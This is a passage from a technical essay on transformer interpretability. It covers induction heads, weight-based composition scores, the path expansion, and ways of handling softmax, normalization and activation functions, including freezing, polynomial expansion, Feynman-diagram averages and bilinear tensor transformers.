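In the example, suppose the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) represent the three words, and $M$ is five times the identity. For the second "Ada", at position 4, the score of position 2 is 5, because the token before position 2 is also "Ada". The other three scores are 0. Softmax gives position 2 a weight of 0.98, and the OV circuit of the second head only has to copy the token at that position.

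This is just one term of the expansion. The keys still contain the original embeddings, so the second "Ada" could also match the first "Ada" directly and copy the wrong word. Taylor points out that a real model's weights have to suppress such competing terms.

Taylor tested the toy circuit on six random vectors repeated three times, and the plot showed the stripes typical of an induction head. But the printed code has its position indices in the wrong order. At each position, it searches for an earlier copy of the next token, which a real model has not seen yet. It should look for an earlier token that followed a copy of the current one. When a sequence repeats exactly, both rules select nearly the same positions, so the plot looks right. If our example continued with "wrote", the correct circuit would still attend to "Lovelace" at the second "Ada", but the printed code would search for an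 earlier "wrote". The notation does little to prevent this mistake, because both legs of $S$ stand for positions, and swapping them turns a previous-token head into a next-token head.

Elhage and colleagues had better evidence that trained models contain the mechanism. They fed a two-layer model random tokens repeated three times, so it could not rely on knowing which words usually go together, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, $M$ should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should copy them, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.) All the induction heads scored near the maximum on this test for both matrices. Positive eigenvalues do not strictly prove copying, but a random matrix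 would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

Real induction heads can be more complex than Taylor's. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes small trained models in which the second layer attends more to positions whose recent context better matches the current one, instead of requiring the exact match described above.

### Scoring composition from the weights

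To find heads that work together, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly a later head picks up what an earlier one writes. For key composition, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The scores for query and value composition replace $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ with its transpose and with $W_{OV}^{h_2}$.

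Scores should be compared with a baseline because even unrelated heads overlap by chance. For randomly oriented 768 × 768 matrices, the score is typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score they measured for random matrices of the same shape, and most pairs of heads scored below that average. In their two-layer model, the only composition that stood out was key composition between one previous-token head and several induction heads.

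That result depended partly on a bug. To save time, their software moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other before taking the norm, which preserves the trace but can change the norm. With the matrices $A$ and $B$ from the first worked example, $AB$ and $BA$ both have a trace of 21, but their norms are about 25.4 and 21.7. The mistaken score happened to be especially sensitive to induction heads and to filter out other composition. The corrected chart still showed the previous-token head, but it also showed two of the induction heads using the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

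A labeled diagram might have made this error visible, because the correct product has two loose legs of size 768, while the mistaken one has two of size 64.

Even when computed correctly, the score has weaknesses. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) object in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that directions with large singular values dominate it. For example, two heads might each use two directions and share one. If both use the shared direction with strength 10 and their other direction with strength 1, the score is 0.99. If the strengths are reversed, the score is 0.01, although the heads still share one of their two directions.

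Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore ignore the strengths and measure only how much the two sets of directions overlap. In GPT-2, their measure ranges from 0 to 64. Random sets of directions give about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so even a value of 8 would be far above chance.

The new measure was tested on 36 heads that earlier work had linked to one task, predicting the next name in a sentence. Pairs of heads were ranked by the new measure and by the composition score, and each ranking was scored on how well its top pairs picked out these heads, where 1 is perfect. The new measure averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The new measure also did better in two other small models. However, the test favors measures that suit this one task. For value composition in GPT-2, three other methods did better than the new measure.

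Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Talking Heads*, also found the original score too noisy to use on a larger model. When they split each head's matrix into rank-1 pieces and scored the pieces separately, clear connections between particular heads emerged.

### Too many paths

With 12 heads in each layer, a path has 13 options at every layer because it can go through one of the heads or skip the layer. Two layers therefore have $13^2 = 169$ paths, of which 1 is direct, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two. Taylor counts only ten terms for two layers because he keeps each layer's heads together and sorts the terms by type of composition.

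GPT-2 has twelve layers. Without its feed-forward layers, it would have

$$13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$$

paths. Checking a million of them per second would take about nine months. The total also leaves out the separate expansion of every head's scores, and Taylor warns that the number of terms grows exponentially with depth.

Running the model once computes the sum, but finding out which terms matter is difficult. If short paths accounted for most of the output, the problem would be manageable, since only 9,649 of the paths go through two heads or fewer. Taylor gives a reason for hope: each head writes to a small part of the residual stream, so many heads might not interact. But he also notes that the heads in a layer together have about as many dimensions as the stream. In GPT-2, 12 heads of size 64 add up to exactly the stream's 768 dimensions, so if all the heads in a layer contribute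 substantially, later heads must interact with some of them.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length matter without listing every path. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention weights held fixed. The first run removed the heads' contributions, and each later run let every head use only the outputs saved from the run before. This limits how many heads a path can go through, so the improvement from one run to the next measures how much the newly allowed, longer paths contribute. In their two-layer model, virtual heads made little difference, and most of the benefit from attention came from single heads in the second layer. Query and key composition could still matter a great deal, because holding the attention weights fixed preserves their effects.

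A diagram can't replace this experiment, because each of the 144 two-head paths looks the same when drawn, however much it contributes to the prediction.

### What the drawings added

The path expansion and the induction head both predate their drawings in Penrose's notation. Elhage and colleagues credit team member Chris Olah with discovering induction heads. They also acknowledge that Dong and colleagues had already derived the path structure while studying what self-attention can represent.

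Taylor's contribution was to make the results easier to read. The six-index tensor for key composition becomes a few shapes joined by lines, and a reader can see which side of the score the earlier head affects. The advantage is smaller for the induction head itself because, as Taylor observes, everything in that circuit is a matrix, so the diagram reduces to an ordinary matrix product, $X M X^{\top} S^{\top}$, where $X$ has one row per position.

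In the talk *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*, based largely on Taylor's paper, Poncini (2024) redrew the same circuit and said at the start that none of the work was original. Poncini did point out that one head's OV circuit has too low a rank to copy every token faithfully, and suggested that several induction heads with the same attention pattern might share the copying, but did not check this. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (2025) also aims to describe known circuits in a new language, translating those of Elhage and colleagues into category theory.

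### Has a diagram led to a new circuit?

A limited search of papers and websites from 2025 and 2026 found no circuit in a trained model that researchers first discovered through tensor diagrams. The search may have missed some examples, and others may be unpublished. Several projects come close, but in each the discovery came from a calculation or an experiment.

The closest work is probably *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025), in which Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues designed networks that are also tree-shaped tensor networks. Tensor networks were essential to the method, but it was an algorithm that identified shallow circuits in small models, by ranking internal directions. Deeper circuits remain harder to interpret, and the researchers left modern architectures to future work.

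*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) applies tensor methods to a small two-layer language model with a modified form of attention. The researchers compared 101 snapshots from the model's training and found abrupt changes that other measures showed less clearly. They did not identify a new circuit behind these changes, and they suggest comparing individual paths as a natural next step.

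Path expansion is still useful. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses it to turn a small transformer, including its feed-forward layers, into a graph with 23 connections. The paper reports strong evidence that a sparse circuit governs each of the model's four modes of behavior. It uses equations, as Elhage and colleagues did.

Yamagiwa and colleagues discovered how one of GPT-2's heads behaves by drawing the heads as dots and joining the pairs with the highest overlap scores. One head in the fifth layer had unusually many connections to both earlier and later heads. They guessed that it mostly attends to its own position and passes information along, and a direct measurement of its attention confirmed the guess. Their drawing differs from a standard tensor diagram because its lines represent values measured from the trained weights, which a tensor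 diagram leaves out.

Most circuit discovery relies on intervention, in which researchers repeatedly change or remove parts of a model and observe the effect on its output. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) tries to reduce the work this takes. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) combines intervention with theory. It keeps only the weight patterns that should matter in theory in small attention-only models, then removes those that turn out not to. This exposed small additions to the induction circuit that a search over whole heads would have missed. These additions reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers instead trained models with nearly all their weights set to zero so that there were few connections to trace.

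According to comments under Riggs's *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (2026), the AI safety group Redwood Research used tensor diagrams in 2022 when it tried to interpret ordinary neural networks by splitting them into terms of different orders. The approach failed, according to the comments, because the number of terms grew exponentially. The group never published the experiments in full.

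## Softmax, normalization and activation functions: what the diagrams cannot contract

The path expansion of an attention-only model is exact only if we treat the attention weights as fixed and leave out normalization, but a transformer computes these weights anew for every text. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream 25 times between its embedding and its unembedding, applies softmax in 144 heads and passes the neurons of 12 feed-forward layers through an activation function. These steps account for very little of the arithmetic, but each one interrupts a chain of contractions.

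### Why nonlinear steps block contraction

Consider a tiny feed-forward layer that takes a single number $x$. Its first matrix turns $x$ into the pair $(x, -x)$, and its second matrix adds the two entries. Without an activation function, the matrices merge into a single number:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 0$$

The layer then outputs 0 for every input. If we put a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between the matrices, an input of 3 becomes (3, −3), then (3, 0), then 3. An input of −3 becomes (−3, 3), then (0, 3), then 3. The layer now computes the absolute value of $x$. No matrix can replace the layer, because a linear map that sends 3 to 3 must send −3 to −3.

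In Taylor's drawings, the ReLU is a bubble around the first matrix and its input. Once we know the input, we can work out everything inside the bubble, but we can't move the first matrix out to merge it with the second. Normalization and softmax cause the same problem. Doubling the residual stream at a position leaves its normalized version unchanged, whereas a linear map would double it. Softmax makes every attention weight depend on all the other scores. A typical route through a layer of GPT-2 passes through only two or three matrices before the next bubble. So although a transformer consists mostly of contractions, we can merge few of them without knowing the text.

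Researchers who want to keep the architecture unchanged have tried freezing the nonlinear steps for one text, approximating them with polynomials, and averaging over random weights.

### Freezing the model at one text

Suppose we run the model once on a text and record every attention weight, the scale factor of every normalization step, and the ratio of every neuron's output to its input. If we hold these numbers fixed, the rest of the model is linear. For example, GPT-2's activation function, GELU, turns an input of 1 into 0.84, so a neuron that received 1 in the recorded run multiplies its input by 0.84 once the ratio is fixed.

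Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, combine the frozen parts into a single tensor for the whole transformer. With the factor for positions on the left of $\otimes$ and the factor for features on the right, the parts of a layer are

$$\mathcal{A} = \sum_h P^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) \otimes \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

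$$\mathcal{M} = (I \otimes M_2)\,\Psi\,(I \otimes M_1)$$

The attention tensor $\mathcal{A}$ is the sum over heads from the path expansion. The normalization tensor $\mathcal{L}$ subtracts the mean of the $D$ features at each position, divides by the recorded standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies by learned scales $\gamma$. In the feed-forward tensor $\mathcal{M}$, $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the layer's two matrices, and the diagonal tensor $\Psi$ holds each neuron's recorded ratio at each position.

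Each residual connection adds the identity, so layer $n$ of a model like GPT-2 becomes

$$\mathcal{T}^{n} = (I + \mathcal{M}^n \mathcal{L}_2^n)(I + \mathcal{A}^n \mathcal{L}_1^n)$$

Multiplying the layers together gives the tensor for the whole model, apart from a constant that comes from the biases.

In a diagram, each shape in a single head or a normalization step sits on either the position leg or the feature leg. $\Psi$ touches both legs, because the same neuron has a different ratio at each position. The tensor for the whole model therefore doesn't split into one matrix for positions and one for features. It needs four legs, with one position leg and one feature leg each for the input and the output.

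For a text of $L$ tokens, this tensor has $L^2D^2$ entries. With 1,000 tokens and GPT-2's 768 features, that is about $6 \times 10^{11}$, nearly 5,000 times the number of parameters in GPT-2. That is too many to read, so Atad and colleagues compute only the slice for one output position, which would have about 590 million entries here. They then reduce each 768 × 768 block to one number that measures an input token's influence. One version takes the norm of the block, and another multiplies the block by the input vector on one side and the output vector on the other. Leaving biases aside, these products add up to the squared length of the output vector, so each one is a token's share of the total.

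### Testing the frozen tensor

To test these numbers, Atad and colleagues ranked the parts of each input (tokens of text or patches of an image), masked up to 30 percent of them in order of rank, and measured how far the model's final vector moved. Masking by a better ranking should move it further. They compared the tensor with eight simpler summaries. Each summary combines the attention matrices within each layer in one of four ways, then multiplies or averages the results across layers. Scores in the table are comparable only within a row.

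| Model | Input | Best tensor score | Best simpler summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | images | above 0.82 | below 0.60 |
| BERT-Base | film reviews | above 0.158 | below 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-Base | film reviews | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 270M | film reviews | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | next-token prediction | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M | next-token prediction | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5 | next-token prediction | 0.892 | 0.934 |

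The tensor is clearly better at classifying images and reviews. For next-token prediction, an average over heads and layers did as well or slightly better, and it takes far less compute. Atad and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict the next token rely mostly on nearby tokens, which would make the test less informative. Even if they are right, there is little evidence that the full tensor is worth computing for ordinary language models.

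In a second experiment, they tested whether frozen tensors carry over from one text to another. For a relation such as the one between an occupation and its usual workplace (teacher and school, for example), they averaged the tensors from three examples, applied the average to new occupations and counted how often the top answer matched that of the full model, Pythia-1B. On most relations, the averaged tensor matched the model more often than did an earlier linear method by Hernandez and colleagues. On some, such as the one linking occupations to ages, both methods performed close to chance. The comparison somewhat favored the tensor, because both methods started from the input embeddings, whereas Hernandez and colleagues had designed theirs for intermediate layers. It also left out cases where the correct answer was not among the model's top 20 tokens.

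### Exact at one input only

The frozen tensor reproduces the model's output for the recorded text exactly, but so do many other linear maps. For example, the function $xy$ equals 6 at $x = 2$ and $y = 3$. Freezing $x$ gives $2y$, which attributes the whole result to $y$, while freezing $y$ gives $3x$, which attributes it to $x$. Both still equal 6. An attention head multiplies attention weights by values, and although both depend on the text, freezing the weights attributes the head's output entirely to the values.

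The frozen model also poorly predicts the effect of small changes in the input. At an input of 1, GELU has a slope of 1.08, but the frozen neuron has a slope of 0.84. If the input rises to 1.1, the true output is 0.951. The frozen neuron gives 0.925, while the tangent to the curve at 1 gives 0.950. If the change in input is a tenth as large, the frozen neuron's error falls about tenfold and the tangent's error falls about a hundredfold.

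Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the input $X$ changes by $\epsilon$. If $F$ is the model and $\mathcal{T}_X$ is the tensor frozen at $X$, then

$$\lVert \mathcal{T}_X(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon) \rVert \le \lVert \mathcal{T}_X \rVert\,\lVert \epsilon \rVert + \lVert F(X+\epsilon) - F(X) \rVert$$

The first term on the right bounds how far the frozen output can move, and the second is how far the true output moves. The proof uses only that the two outputs agree at $X$, so the same inequality holds for any linear map that agrees with the model there, including one that attributes the output to the wrong tokens. The inequality therefore doesn't show that the frozen tensor is a good approximation near $X$.

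Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze much larger models in a similar way, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At 32-bit precision, the frozen maps reproduced the output vectors with a relative error of about one in a million. Despite the title, Golden explains that this accuracy holds only at the recorded input, not near it, so each new text needs a new calculation.

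For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominated each frozen matrix. Some corresponded to likely next words such as "most", and others to places around the Golden Gate Bridge. This helps us interpret a single prediction, but it is weaker evidence for Golden's broader conclusion that language models operate in very few dimensions, because a rank-1 matrix can always map one given vector to another.

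### Why the model attended there

Anthropic's attribution graphs also depend on freezing. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the attention weights and the scale factors of normalization, and train a substitute for the feed-forward layers. The substitute is made of features, each meant to stand for a recognizable concept. The largest one for their 18-layer test model has 10 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at any position. For a given text, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the researchers draw these contributions as arrows.

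On its own, the substitute chose the same next token as the original model for half of the test texts. To study one text, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the substitute misses, so that the outputs match exactly. This forced match cannot show whether the mechanism is right, so they tested the graphs by changing the model's internal activity. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. One layer after a change, the frozen and original models had moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. They suspect that their treatment of normalization is one reason the effect sizes were so far off.

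A more serious problem is that freezing attention removes the explanation of why a head attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with another "Aunt", predicts "Sally". The attribution graph traces this prediction directly to the earlier "Sally". It omits the search for a word that followed "Aunt", which is the main function of an induction head. Haiku also correctly chooses 1945 from three possible years for the end of World War II. The graph traces its answer, "B", to the tokens following that option's label, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report that this limitation makes the graphs essentially useless in many cases.

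Much of what freezing discards is itself a contraction, however. Before softmax, the score is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write each residual stream vector as a sum of features. If $u_a$ are the features at the query position and $v_b$ those at the key position, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_b$$

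With a hundred features at each position, this gives 10,000 terms, which the researchers sort by size. In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of these heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

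They also found a mechanism they had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend to "banana" when the color fits, and others attend to it when the color clashes. Haiku does not seem to recall the color of bananas first and then compare the two colors. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. They found this by multiplying out a contraction, though they used ordinary algebra and learned features rather than tensor diagrams.

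A full account of one attention score doesn't explain the attention weight, because softmax also depends on the scores at other positions. A score of 2 gets a weight of 0.88 if the only other position has a score of 0, but 0.05 if a third position has a score of 5. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions matter. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also trace why heads attend where they do, without training a substitute model, but their circuits describe one prompt at a time.

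### Expanding in polynomials

A polynomial can approximate a nonlinear step for many inputs at once. Near zero, GELU is roughly

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) \approx 0.5\,z + 0.399\,z^2 - 0.066\,z^4$$

Polynomials suit tensor diagrams because a power of the input is the same input drawn several times. For a neuron with weights $w$, for example,

$$(w \cdot x)^2 = \sum_{a,b} w_a w_b\, x_a x_b$$

The accuracy depends heavily on the size of the input. At $z = 0.5$, the first two terms give 0.350, close to the true value of 0.346. At $z = 3$, the first two terms give 5.1 and all three give −0.3, but the true value is 3.0. ReLU has no useful series of this kind because of its corner at zero. A ReLU layer is piecewise linear, and *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) points out that it therefore can't exactly match a polynomial of degree 2 or higher on any region, however small.

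*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomials that best fit a feed-forward network on average, instead of matching it closely at a single point. Quadratic polynomials explained more than 95 percent of the variance in the outputs of the paper's networks, even at the end of training. But variance is an average, so a polynomial can score well and still be badly wrong on rare inputs that matter. Stacking layers also raises the order quickly. Two quadratic layers produce terms up to order 4, and twelve produce terms up to order 4,096.

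In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe Redwood's unpublished 2022 attempt to rewrite transformers with two to four layers as sums of terms. First-order terms describe how individual words affect the prediction, and higher-order terms describe how words act together. Greenblatt rewrote the models this way to learn how a small model predicts whether the next word is more likely to be "is" or "was". Many circuit studies start from a behavior that looks easy to explain, but this one accounts for a relatively large part of a model's prediction error.

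The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the order. A text of 100 tokens contains 4,950 pairs of tokens, 161,700 triples and about 75 million sets of five. At the fifth order, Greenblatt recalls, "you end up with these insane matrix multiplication tensor diagram expression-type things." Tensor diagrams could represent these terms but not reduce their number, and the group wrote a lot of code to make computing them feasible.

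After reading large amounts of web text, Greenblatt found a jumble of small rules even in the terms that were feasible to study. The effects of single words added up, second-order terms subtracted part of the total, and capitalization changed how strongly the model attended to a word. These rules had no short description, and there was no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model. A faster computer would have let Greenblatt study more terms without making the rules simpler.

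Greenblatt also warns that researchers often find one mechanism behind a behavior and present it as the explanation. An experiment may show that the mechanism has an effect, even though many others contribute, some of them more. Greenblatt thinks expansion by order is somewhat promising but probably the wrong strategy, because it doesn't match how models work. These are recollections from years later, about very small models. The group made more progress with language models built from polynomials, where the expansion needs no approximation.

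### Averaging over random weights

Training usually starts from random weights. Feynman diagrams can describe the average over all the networks that such a random choice might produce. They rely on a fact about numbers drawn from normal distributions with a mean of zero. The average of a product of four of them is a sum over the three ways of pairing them off:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_1z_2z_3z_4] = \mathbb{E}[z_1z_2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_3z_4] + \mathbb{E}[z_1z_3]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2z_4] + \mathbb{E}[z_1z_4]\,\mathbb{E}[z_2z_3]$$

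Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, introduce the method with a linear network that has one hidden layer of $n$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i\,(Ux)_i$$

The entries of $V$ and $U$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the average of $f(x_1)f(x_2)$, we start with the average of $V_iV_j$, which is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. This is the identity matrix, so we draw it as a bare line between the two copies of $f$. Pairing the entries of $U$ gives a second line between the same two points, and the two lines form a closed loop. The loop equals $n$, just as a closed loop equals $N$ in a birdtrack calculation. Each copy of $f$ contributes $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the width $n$ cancels and the average is $x_1 \cdot x_2$.

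With four copies of $f$, the width no longer cancels completely. There are three ways to pair the $V$s and three ways to pair the $U$s, which makes nine diagrams. In three of them, the two pairings are the same. This gives two loops and a contribution of $n^2/n^2 = 1$. In the other six, the lines run through all four copies in a single loop, which contributes $n/n^2 = 1/n$. For a single input of length 1,

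$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)^4] = 3 + \frac{6}{n}$$

For a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the answer would be exactly 3, so the term $6/n$ is the correction for finite width. With 100 neurons, it is 0.06.

Dyer and Gur-Ari conjectured a general rule for how fast such averages shrink as networks get wider. They proved it for linear networks and a few nonlinear cases, and tested it on networks with up to 8,192 neurons per layer. They applied it to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how a training step on one input changes the output for another. According to the rule, the kernel changes by about $1/n$ during the training of a wide network with $n$ neurons per layer. An earlier proof had given the weaker bound of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

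Their rule gives only the rate. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, extended the diagrams to calculate the corrections themselves. Blobs in these diagrams stand for averages involving the activation function, and a computer evaluates those averages numerically. For feed-forward networks with more than about 20 neurons per layer, the results closely matched averages over at least 100,000 random networks. They also used five diagrams to derive what they believe is a new formula for the average kernel, and proved that initial weights chosen to keep signals stable in very wide networks also keep the kernel stable at finite width.

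So far, these kernel calculations cover only plain feed-forward networks, and softmax makes attention harder. *Neural Network Quantum Field Theory from Transformer Architectures* (2026) shows that the parts of a random attention head all depend on the same softmax weights, so they remain statistically dependent and the head's output doesn't become normally distributed even at infinite width.

We can't identify the mechanism in a trained network from a result about the average network. Before training, flipping the sign of every $V_i$ turns $f$ into $-f$, and both networks are equally likely, so the average output is zero for every input. The neurons in a layer are also interchangeable in the average, but to explain a trained model we have to identify what particular neurons or heads do. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, one head learned to attend to the previous token.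 A different head might learn to do this in another training run, and averaging over the two runs would hide the circuit in both.

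## Transformers built only from multiplication and addition

Some researchers train transformers that use products in place of softmax and the activation functions, rather than working around those functions. Up to the final softmax, such a model computes a polynomial, so its weights form a tensor network with no bubbles. These tensor transformers are worth training only if they perform about as well as ordinary ones and their simpler algebra helps people understand them.

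### A layer that multiplies

Where an ordinary feed-forward layer applies an activation function, a bilinear layer expands its input with two matrices, $L$ and $R$, and multiplies the results entry by entry. A third matrix, $D$, maps the product back to the original length:

$$B(x) = D(Lx \odot Rx)$$

A layer with two inputs and one neuron, where $L = (1, 1)$, $R = (1, -1)$ and $D = 1$, computes $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. For the input (3, 2), $L$ gives the sum 5 and $R$ gives the difference 1, so the output is $5 \times 1 = 5$.

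With indices, the layer becomes

$$B(x)_i = \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\, x_j x_k, \qquad T_{ijk} = \sum_h D_{ih} L_{hj} R_{hk}$$

In a diagram, $D$, $L$ and $R$ meet at Taylor's junction for entry-by-entry products. Contracting the lines between them leaves a single tensor with one output leg and two input legs, each taking a copy of $x$. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) used this to extend the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues, which had covered only attention, to models with feed-forward layers.

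Nobody needs to store $T$ in full. For a layer with 768 features and 2,048 neurons, $T$ has about 453 million entries, while the three matrices have 4.7 million in total.

A purely quadratic layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Adding a constant 1 to the input removes this restriction, because a neuron can then compute something like $(x+1)(x+2) = x^2 + 3x + 2$, which also has linear and constant terms. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that leaving out these terms did no harm in most of their experiments. The exception was an image task in which the model had to learn a threshold.

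The algebra is useful when researchers add a vector $v$ to the residual stream to change a model's behavior, a technique known as steering. For a bilinear layer,

$$B(x+v) = B(x) + D(Lx \odot Rv + Lv \odot Rx) + B(v)$$

The last term depends only on the weights and $v$, so we can calculate it without running the model on any text. The middle term gives the interaction of $v$ with any other direction we choose. A ReLU layer has no such formula, because $v$ may switch neurons on or off, and which ones it switches depends on $x$.

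Many recent language models, including DeepSeek-V3, use a close relative called SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = D(\mathrm{swish}(Lx) \odot Rx), \qquad \mathrm{swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SwiGLU differs from a bilinear layer only in applying the swish function to the output of $L$. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. If a neuron gets 2 from $L$ and 3 from $R$, the bilinear layer gives 6 and SwiGLU gives 5.3. If $L$ gives −2 instead, the bilinear layer gives −6 and SwiGLU gives −0.7.

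### Attention without softmax

Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores for each pair of positions. The product replaces the softmax weight:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)(q'_i \cdot k'_j)\, W_V\, x_j$$

If the two scores for a position are 2 and 3, its weight is 6. If they are 2 and −1, its weight is −2, and the head subtracts that position's value instead of adding it. The weights don't have to add up to 1.

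Unlike a softmax weight, a bilinear weight depends only on the two positions it connects, so explaining the scores also explains the weight.

### A tree in place of a giant tensor

The residual stream appears five times in the formula for $h_i$, twice in each of the two scores and once in the value, so bilinear attention is a polynomial of degree 5. A bilinear layer has degree 2. Degrees multiply when one layer feeds the next, so an attention layer followed by a bilinear layer has degree 10, and a model with twelve such pairs has degree $10^{12}$.

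The degree of a stack of bilinear layers alone grows more slowly, reaching $2^L$ after $L$ layers. The image model in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* has three layers, so its degree is 8. Its internal vectors have 256 entries, and it outputs a score for each of ten digits. Written in full, the tensor from the embedded image to those scores would have about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ entries, but the three layers store only about 400,000 numbers.

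The drawing of this network is a tree. The last layer appears once, the middle layer twice and the first layer four times, with eight copies of the embedded image at the bottom. Since the copies of a layer are identical, a computer needs to store each layer only once. It can also do some calculations on the whole tensor by working through the tree one layer at a time. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this layer-by-layer method to compare two networks, much as physicists compare two quantum states by contracting a ladder-shaped diagram rung by rung.

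However, the tree doesn't reduce the number of terms in the polynomial. Expanding a tensor transformer term by term would be exact, but the number of terms would still grow exponentially, as Redwood's researchers found in ordinary transformers.

### Is normalization a tensor network?

High-degree polynomials are sensitive to the size of their input. Doubling the embedded image multiplies the degree-8 terms of the three-layer model by 256. Normalization keeps the values in a manageable range. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. For (3, 4) the mean square is 12.5, so RMSNorm divides by 3.54 and gives (0.85, 1.13), before any learned scaling.

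Logan Riggs, a senior author of the paper by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, has said that RMSNorm can be treated as a tensor network, but this can't be literally true. Tensor networks compute polynomials of their inputs. RMSNorm gives the same result for $x$ and $2x$, and the only polynomials with that property are constants.

The claim holds in weaker forms, such as when RMSNorm is replaced with something simpler. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* divides by an average over many training examples, then folds that average into the weights as a fixed number after training. In their language model, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divide the activations just before the unembedding by one number for the whole text, calculated from its first token. This can make the predicted probabilities sharper or flatter, but it doesn't change which token gets the highest score.

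We can also divide after a bilinear layer instead of before it. *Flash normalization* (2024) shows that the result is the same if we divide by the mean square instead of its square root. In the one-neuron example, the input (3, 4) gives $7 \cdot (-1) = -7$, and dividing by 12.5 gives −0.56, the same as normalizing first. Without the square root, the result is one polynomial divided by another, and both are tensor networks. In bilinear attention, this removes the square root for the position that attends, which appears twice in each product, but not for the position it attends to, which appears three times.

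Riggs's test models also normalize the queries and keys. Riggs acknowledges that this step isn't a tensor network, so a small part of each model falls outside the algebra.

### What bilinear layers cost

The first large comparison, in Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), was not about interpretability. Shazeer tested several feed-forward layers, matched for parameters and computation, in a transformer that fills in missing stretches of text. After 524,288 training steps, the loss (lower is better) was 1.677 for an ordinary ReLU layer, 1.648 for the bilinear layer and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Each design was trained in full only once, but repeated shorter runs varied by only 0.003 to 0.010. Shazeer does not explain the gains, attributing them to "divine benevolence".

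Pearce and colleagues trained models with about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. The SwiGLU model needed 6 percent less data to match the bilinear model's final loss. Given equal training time, the two reached almost the same loss, because the bilinear layer is slightly faster to compute.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to close the remaining gap with an activation function called Signed Quadratic Shrink. It takes the place of swish and has the form

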